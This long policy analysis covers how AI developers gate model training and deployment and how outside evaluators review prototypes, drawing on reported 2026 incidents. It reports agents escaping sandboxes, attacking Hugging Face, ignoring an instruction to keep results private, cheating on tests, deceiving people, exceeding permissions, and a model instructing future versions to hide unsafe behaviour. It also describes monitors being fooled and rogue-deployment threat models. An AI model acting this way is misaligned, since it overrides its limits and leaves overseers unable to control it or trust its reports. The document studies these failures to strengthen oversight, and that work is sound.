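| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | Anthropic no longer promises a pause if it lacks a significant lead | Executives; under the 2025 policy, high-risk cases also went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some directors |
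| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | At the High level, release; at the Critical level, development too, until safeguards are sufficient | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Launch, until a safety case passes review; also large internal deployments of models that are very strong at AI research | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council |
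| Meta (2025) | Development, if the model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot reduce the risk | A leadership team |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes most clearly between release and earlier stages. It classes a capability as High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and as Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. A model with a High capability needs security controls during development, but its other safeguards have to be sufficient only before deployment. If a model has a Critical capability, those other safeguards must also be sufficient during development, whatever the company plans to do with the model. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The group then makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders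 can reject.

Meta's threshold depends on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. That sounds reasonable for deciding whether to release a model, since withholding it achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But it is a poor test for a prototype that might break into other companies' systems on its own, because such a break-in is no less harmful if a similar model exists elsewhere.

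OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about legal compliance, is less strict about timing. It says that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including during development. This allows early testing but doesn't commit OpenAI to it.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out a more detailed scheme. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

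During research, OpenAI trains, tests and uses models in sandboxes. It relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it cannot yet be confident that an unfinished model will behave well. Frontier models train without live internet access. Each sandbox restricts what the model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and outer barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described these teams escaping hardened virtual machines, finding new routes to the internet and communicating between tasks meant to be isolated.

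If containment fails, staff can stop a job with a system called the Control Room. OpenAI says the system can cut off further model outputs within 35 seconds of an order. Ending the September run by hand had taken about two and a half hours. The Control Room is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers do not have to build an off switch into every job.

Once a model passes the first review, OpenAI can give it to employees for practical work. The model may then have much more access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, so isolation offers less protection. OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, on limits built into the surrounding system, and on live monitoring of every internal deployment that uses tools. The monitoring checks for attempts to get around restrictions, take data out or send sensitive information to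 unauthorised destinations.

After the second review, people and organisations outside OpenAI can use the model. Alignment and system-level controls then matter even more, because OpenAI has far less influence over what customers ask the model to do or what they connect it to.

The scheme includes a checkpoint before internal deployment, where most laws have none. But OpenAI says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, so a model could presumably move forward without the group's review. The line between research and internal deployment also depends on what counts as practical work, so OpenAI could have produced its mathematical manuscripts during the research stage, as an evaluation, before any review for internal use.

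OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, describes three sources of evidence for reviewers: fixed tests of known problems, observations from training and real use, and AI auditors that keep changing a task to provoke misbehaviour. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks how often monitors flag misaligned behaviour and uses the trend to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. This evidence is limited because monitors can miss misbehaviour and rare failures may take a long time to appear.

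In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being graded obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. People usually worry about the opposite, that models behave well only when they think they are being tested. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models even though it gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour. A reviewer can therefore rely on such a test more to judge whether a new checkpoint is better than the last one than to judge whether it will misbehave less than, say, once in a thousand tasks.

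### Safety cases for training

The November reviews determine whether a model may leave the research stage, but the July attack and the September escape both happened during that stage. On 28 September, eight days after the escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

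Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace this method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers could use safety cases to justify developing a model as well as deploying it.

For AI, a safety case usually argues that the model is unable to do serious harm, that controls would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. The first argument no longer works for a model that can break into computer systems, so OpenAI's proposed case has to rely on the other two. It covers three technical areas:

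- **Alignment training.** The developer checks training data and tasks, using both people and AI agents, for flaws that would reward cheating. It tracks whether the model recognises tests, and sets levels at which this blocks the run. Automated graders do not see the model's written reasoning, because training against that reasoning could teach the model to hide its intentions.
- **Containment.** The developer attacks its own sandboxes and network barriers using checkpoints from the run, then fixes what it finds. It also stores records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
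- **Monitoring.** The developer shows that its monitors catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They also do not require a safety case for pre-training, although thieves can steal a checkpoint at that stage.

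*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI decides whether a training run may go ahead. Once the training team has written its safety case, a member of another team looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case in performance reviews, and auditors get enough access to check it. OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run if a new problem undermines the case. After a serious incident, it has to investigate the cause and publish its findings.

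A safety case is unreliable if its assumptions are wrong. The September run already had a safety case, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Someone writing a dissent report might have questioned that assumption, but finding the incorrect network setting would probably have required attacking the system as well as reading about it.

Several layers of protection help most when they fail independently. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that containment fails in one run out of 100, and that monitoring and the emergency stop together fail in one out of 20. If these failures are unrelated, both occur in one run out of 2,000. If the model that escapes containment is also good at avoiding monitors, both will occur more often than that. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it cannot yet make its own as rigorous as those in aviation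 or nuclear power.

### What stopped models in 2026

OpenAI stopped work on its models or held them back several times in 2026. These decisions show whether the company found the danger at its gates or acted only after something had gone wrong.

| Decision | What stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model, disclosed in July | Internal use, until OpenAI had improved the safeguards | Incidents during internal use |
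| Pauses after the Hugging Face attack, July and August | Some frontier workloads, including the largest planned reinforcement learning run | The attack |
| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August | Internal work on the model, until it met stricter security requirements | A capability gate, made stricter after the attack |
| Training pause, September | Training and testing of the most capable models for 11 days | An agent's escape to the internet |
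| GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | The public release planned for October | Internal tests |

OpenAI's checks before internal use failed with the long-horizon model. The model passed its tests, and staff were already using it when it ignored an instruction to keep benchmark results private, got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that no law required OpenAI to withdraw the model. OpenAI withdrew it anyway, although this did some harm to its own research. But it disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and until then nobody outside the company could judge whether its response was good enough.

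Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that in August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused frontier workloads that could run code or use the internet and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Deployment-focused reinforcement learning stopped for two weeks. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that people would have to stop work for "as long as it takes" to bring the runs up to the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The largest run started on 28 August.

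The pause on Astra itself was closer to how a gate should work. Internal tests suggested that the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI stopped internal work on it before it had caused any known harm. At that level, the framework requires sufficient safeguards during development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. Two days later, less than four weeks after the pause, the company began releasing the model. The Critical rating therefore led to more safeguards and a short delay, but did not prevent the model's release to customers.

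OpenAI has also used the rating to limit who gets a model. In November it gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, which is built to find and exploit security flaws, and offered the model only to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

The September pause followed an incident and lasted until OpenAI had strengthened its containment. The company now monitors every frontier reinforcement learning run and evaluation. When it ran the records of the July attack through the new monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying that attack, so a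 new kind of attack would be a harder test.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a release gate stopping a commercial product. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had dropped the October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company kept using the base model for further training, which makes sense if more training can correct the fault. OpenAI's three-stage scheme allows this, since a model that fails the release review can go back to research. But dropping the release protected only future customers, and OpenAI still had to protect the weights from theft and contain any models it trained from them. The test results may not have been the only reason for the decision, because the news came during the training pause, when the company was under unusual pressure to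 be careful.

Three of the five decisions in the table followed incidents. The gates may have caught more than the other two problems, because a company has little reason to announce that a checkpoint failed a routine test and went back for more training. The public record probably includes most large pauses but few small ones.

### Developers as their own judges

Critics object that the company that wants to release a model also writes the test, marks it and can change the pass mark. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the field being new isn't the only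 reason for the low scores.

Many of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like a pause, and leave it unclear who has the final say. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that became weaker in later versions without a clear explanation. They assessed only the written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests, and several policies have changed since. OpenAI's September guidelines address one of the criticisms by naming the kinds of leaders who can veto a run.

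Some gates also depend on what competitors do. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall risk does not increase. Anthropic's condition about a significant lead has a similar effect. Both companies can argue that stopping alone may give the lead to a less careful competitor. But if several companies reason this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

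California's attorney general alleges more broadly, in his suit against OpenAI, that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can point to its new monitoring, which has a computing overhead of about 20% according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and to the September pause, which delayed its best models. It has also agreed to let outside assessors examine some of its models and training. Anthropic told TechCrunch that it had delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incident.

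OpenAI's main reply is that companies need common checkpoints. On 30 November it proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each agreed level of capability, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first level would depend on whether the developer can still monitor the model reliably. With shared standards, a careful company would not fall behind competitors by pausing. But OpenAI did not settle how to enforce the limits. In September it had proposed international technical standards and said it did not intend them as a licensing system, mandatory pre-release checks or model approval, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

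The proposed measure of capability is perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's next-token predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Developers can measure perplexity on any checkpoint, including one from partway through pre-training. But like loss, it doesn't measure any particular skill. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and that the figures are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but it measured it on internal code, so outsiders cannot check the results.

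## Can outside reviewers follow a model through its development?

Developers decide for themselves whether an unfinished model moves to the next stage, and outsiders usually see neither the test results nor the reasons for the decision. A rule could require outside review at a single point, but any point chosen would miss some cases. Reviewers could instead keep examining models as they change, or examine the developer every few months, whatever models it has at the time.

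Approaches differ in how much outsiders see. A company can report on the models its staff use. It can also let outsiders test those models at regular intervals and ask how it uses them. Embedded evaluators can see the most, including training runs in progress.

### Reports on models in internal use

California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both require reports that touch on internal use. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what a developer should disclose about it, and they propose disclosures in four categories. The table gives examples and what an outsider could learn from them.

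| Category | What the developer would disclose | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on a few tests of coding and AI research; the share of internal computing that goes to these models | How far internal models are ahead of public ones, and how much the company relies on them |
| Usage | The models' tasks; how long they work without human direction; the share of changes to training code that an expert reviews | How much damage an error could do before anyone noticed |
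| Safeguards | What the company monitors, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool the monitors | Whether anyone has tested the safeguards under attack |
| Governance | Banned uses, who has access, and planned responses to worrying behaviour | How easily an insider could misuse a model |

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish only summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or to third parties bound by confidentiality. Exact computing figures could alert competitors to a new pre-training run, which might lead them to speed up their own research. Details of the safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. Sometimes a short delay in publication would be enough. For example, a company could immediately tell auditors how an internal model is related to its products and tell the public later. Developers would report test scores after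 each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever came first.

Outsiders would then hear regularly about models they might not otherwise know existed, but they would still depend on the company's own account. Anthropic's risk reports already work much like this, and in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) admits that he was wrong to be sceptical of them. He found a lot of new information in the August edition, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to disclose. His approval assumes that Anthropic did not leave out the worst information, and readers cannot check that assumption.

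Outside reviewers who see non-public material can at least check a company's reasoning. In a February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with additional non-public material from Anthropic, and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its claim. A company can therefore publish a long risk assessment and still fail to convince a reviewer who knows more than the public does, although METR's review did not show that the model was dangerous.

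### Reviewing the company rather than the model

METR tried a deeper kind of review with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI development was moving. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

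METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It looked at the agents' means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. It based its view of the agents' motives mainly on real incidents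 and training incentives, and gave little weight to tests designed to measure tendencies.

To assess opportunity, METR drew partly on three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's monitoring by its researcher, who stood in for an AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attacks almost immediately. METR found this reassuring because the most advanced models still had to reason in words to do hard tasks, so monitors could read their equivalent of those notes. The reassurance lasts only as long as models need written reasoning and developers don't train them to disguise it.

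METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The warning was timely, because OpenAI's agents were already getting around their restrictions in training runs in May. But METR's evidence came from the models of February and March, so OpenAI could not have learned about the May runs from it.

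The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. They could still redact or anonymise their own information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR says its need for good working relationships influenced the design and its later decisions. It contested few redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

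### What entity-based rules leave unsolved

METR calls its exercise "entity-based" because it examined companies rather than particular models. A law can also be entity-based, with duties for any developer that meets some condition, such as a certain level of revenue or research spending. Those duties would cover all the developer's models, finished or not. SB 53 is already partly entity-based, because large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments, even when they have no release planned.

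A rule that opens prototypes to review as well as finished models avoids arguments about whether a checkpoint is finished or counts as a new model. It also prevents a developer from avoiding review by calling a model a prototype. For assessing misalignment, METR considers periodic assessment of a company much more promising than the current practice of assessing a single model when it is publicly deployed.

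The rule would still have to specify which companies it covers. A small company could fall below the revenue threshold and still build a dangerous model by distilling a larger one. Reviewers could not test every checkpoint, so they would also have to choose which models to test. METR sensibly asked for the most capable models, but a weaker model with fewer restrictions could do more harm. A manager could not rely on a finding about the company as a whole to decide whether staff can safely start using a particular checkpoint, so developers would still need their own checks before internal use.

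Timing also remains a problem. METR published its findings 64 days after the assessment period ended, and it tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026. A December exercise would come about nine months after the first. At the growth rate UK AISI estimated in February, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would almost quadruple in that time.

Reviewers can reduce this problem by adding tests between the regular assessments. UK AISI suggests testing a model when it exceeds the previous best during training or when the developer significantly changes the system around it. It also suggests retesting after outside advances that help users get more out of a model. These extra tests need triggers, so an entity-based rule does not entirely avoid the difficulty of choosing them. But a badly chosen trigger would do less damage, because the next regular review would cover the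 model anyway.

### Could outsiders have prevented the Hugging Face attack?

Apollo Research argues for more continuous access. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, researchers at Apollo and elsewhere think that outside observers permanently inside OpenAI, following its safety tests, could have prevented the July attack. Critics say reviews held only close to launch come too late to detect scheming during training and leave risky internal use unmonitored.

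The attack supports the claim that testing final checkpoints is not enough. Transformer noted that none of the model versions involved was publicly available. Apollo's own assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol just before the attack had been largely reassuring.

But other tests had shown the behaviour behind the attack. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Mowshowitz cites UK AISI's finding that Sol tried to cheat on its tests 12.6% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%. At least half the time, Sol noticed the restriction it was breaking and broke it anyway. With two older models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the most common form of cheating was to attack a system other than the target, which is what the agents did to Hugging Face.

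Tests of models OpenAI sold could therefore reveal the tendency, but not the weak isolation around the research model or the message board its agents had built. Apollo's argument is right about this incident, but it is too strong if it means that tests near release could not have given any warning.

It is harder to judge whether outside evaluators working inside the company would have prevented the attack. Mowshowitz writes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that OpenAI had received repeated warnings about its models escaping from sandboxes and that it ran the test without meaningful supervision. An embedded evaluator assigned to that test could have noticed both problems, but would still have had to persuade OpenAI to stop the run.

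Apollo Research acknowledges that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could learn. But it argues that detecting scheming takes skills that are not central to building products, and that one outside group could develop those skills and use them at several companies. The group could also examine sensitive records and publish only its conclusion, so that the public could trust the developer's claims more without the developer revealing its methods. Apollo says expertise could be shared this way only if such assessments became normal across the industry.

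Some evidence suggests that training records contain signs of problems that a final test would miss. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A reviewer who saw only the finished model's answers would not know when this began or whether training had rewarded it.

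### Trials at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR and Redwood Research tested this kind of access at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, starting the day after the company linked the attack to its models. CNA reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site, and they worked on company devices, which never left the building. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and security restrictions. OpenAI says it has fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

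OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary in October. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose anything it redacted. Some secrecy is reasonable when a report describes ways around a security system. But a regulator could have read the full report and checked the repairs, and these terms did not guarantee that any outsider would do either.

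METR's investigation at Anthropic lasted longer and covered a question that the company's safety commitments depend on. Anthropic plans to strengthen its security and monitoring before AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached that point. It then gave METR about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, to examine the claim.

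METR interviewed researchers and saw test scores for unreleased models, data on how Anthropic trains its AI, and estimates of future progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three internal models. One finished training in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. METR published its report on 5 November, so it assessed them before any customer had used them, a few weeks or months after their training ended.

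METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, it estimated that the overall speed-up was about twofold, with a range from 1.3 to 3. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The METR team had some disagreements about the evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already, though Cotra was giving a personal reading of the report and not speaking for its team.

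The public cannot check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR could publish its conclusion and mention the redactions, but it acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was concerned about. This is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't justify keeping it from a second reviewer. Anthropic could give it confidentially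 to a regulator or another evaluator, who could then confirm or dispute METR's estimate, much as Charnock and colleagues recommend for other sensitive details.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced the first phase of its embedded assessments, with three research organisations (Apollo Research, METR and Transluce) and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. The table draws on ITPro and on OpenAI's announcement as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

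| Assessor | What it will examine | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones; training data; monitoring records; approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
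| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI's own post-training evaluations |
| Goodfire | Problems that appear while a model is in training | The model's internal activity |

METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed to a second assessment, which would cover the monitoring system. METR will set its own priorities within the chosen run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That is a fair description, but a developer that finds a fault during training can still correct it.

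Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims.

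OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Under these terms, Apollo can give readers more than METR and Redwood could after the summer pilot, because readers will at least learn where evidence is missing and why it matters.

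OpenAI limits Apollo's access in the pilot. It chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI can also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Apollo thinks truly independent assessors need the same access as employees, and it calls the pilot a first step.

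Critics have compared these terms with a September promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the partners are credible, but he says they fall short of Altman's promise. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the promise.

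Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes two other critics. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The published terms support his main point, though as a former employee he may have a grievance.

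OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can use a process to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. This makes the restrictions less severe than a fixed list of contacts would be, but assessors still don't have the same access as an ordinary employee, who can talk to a colleague without first asking the company to approve the conversation.

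The restriction on messages could be very important. Before the July attack, an assessor who could see only the agents' logs might have found the agents' message board without learning that OpenAI's staff already knew about it and had let the run continue.

### Who pays, and who is independent?

Anthropic promised embedded evaluators before OpenAI did, and on 18 September it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, testing and attacking models, assessing their alignment and examining their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access "comparable to an employee's", which would let the evaluators observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff.

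As described, this is broader than what OpenAI has granted. But Anthropic was describing a plan and said many details were undecided, including how evaluators should report their findings. Unlike Apollo's terms, the announcement does not specify what Accenture may publish or what Anthropic may redact.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly because the work is urgent, but thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture will also work with other developers, and Anthropic with other evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

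On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. They wrote that an evaluator should not belong to a frontier AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. If Accenture published a damaging report, it could lose consulting business as well as the evaluation contract. Anthropic says that evaluators do not reduce its responsibility for its models' safety, but this does not address Accenture's incentives.

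METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which addresses concerns about money better than concerns about personal connections.

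Even unpaid evaluators may have to share control of what they write. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. Anthropic and METR are now discussing embedded work that METR would fund itself, but METR would still need Anthropic's permission to enter the building and to return for the next assessment.

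## Should a research prototype be open to outside review?

So far, outsiders have reviewed unfinished models only with the developer's consent. A legal duty would reach companies that would rather not take part. The case for one has four premises:

1. Some research prototypes can seriously harm people outside the company.
2. The developer does not bear the full cost of that harm and may understate the risk.
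3. Outside reviewers can find problems at this stage that the developer misses.
4. The benefit of review is greater than its cost to research.

If all four are true, at least some prototypes should be open to review. It would take stronger evidence of danger and more trust in the reviewer to justify opening every prototype to review or giving a reviewer the power to stop the work.

### Most prototypes are harmless

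A research model led the July attack on Hugging Face, so some prototypes can clearly harm outsiders. But most are small models, failed ideas or slight variations on something the developer already understands, so nearly all the effort of reviewing every prototype would be wasted. The damage so far has also been limited. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents leading labs have recently disclosed caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion.

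Outside review could be justified even if only some prototypes are dangerous, provided that a rule can identify them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer makes 200 prototypes a year and two are dangerous. If a team of outsiders spent 20 business days on each prototype, the reviews would take 4,000 team-days. A quick screen based on compute, access to tools and a short capability test might flag both dangerous models and 10% of the others, leaving about 22 reviews, or 440 team-days. The developer would probably run the screen itself, so outsiders would need to check a sample of the models it cleared.

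Selection also answers much of the worry about small and academic laboratories. Filling in forms and hosting reviewers takes a much larger share of a ten-person laboratory's budget than of OpenAI's. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that a compute threshold avoids this problem, because no academic group or start-up can raise the money for a frontier training run. The argument is convincing for a threshold close to the frontier, but such a threshold would miss a small laboratory that distils a dangerous model from a larger one. It would be more reasonable to require that laboratory to send the regulator a short notice than to undergo a month of testing.

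### Who pays for an accident

Developers already have reasons to be careful. An accident can bring lawsuits, bad publicity and long pauses in training. OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed models without a legal order. Developers also know their models better than anyone else.

Even a careful company will do too little if other people bear most of the damage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a better isolation system costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. The system is worth $50 million to society, but only $5 million to a company that expects to pay a tenth of the damage. Because that is less than the system costs, the company could decide against it even with an honest estimate of the risk. Staff who have spent months on a model may also be too optimistic about it.

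An alternative to review is to use liability law to make companies pay in full for the harm they cause. This may work better for damage that a company can afford, since nobody has to inspect anything. But victims can sue only if they know who harmed them, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach after its models' intrusions had noticed them. Some harms, such as a pandemic, would also be too large for any company to pay for.

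Government review could weaken liability. In *Cato’s Londoño* (Cato Institute, 2026), the policy analyst Juan Londoño asks whether a laboratory that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage once the government had given its approval. Lawmakers can address this by stating in law that passing a review is no defence in court.

### Whether outsiders would find anything

An early test can mislead a reviewer into wrongly reassuring people or holding up a harmless model. Another objection is that OpenAI already had warning signs before the July attack and failed to act on them.

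Outside review is still useful despite both points. Early results can justify more caution, even though they cannot justify less. Reviewers can also test the isolation, monitoring and emergency stop, which don't depend on the model being finished. METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses in such safeguards at OpenAI. An outsider with no stake in the schedule is also more likely to demand an explanation for the ignored warnings, though this achieves little if the company can ignore the demand.

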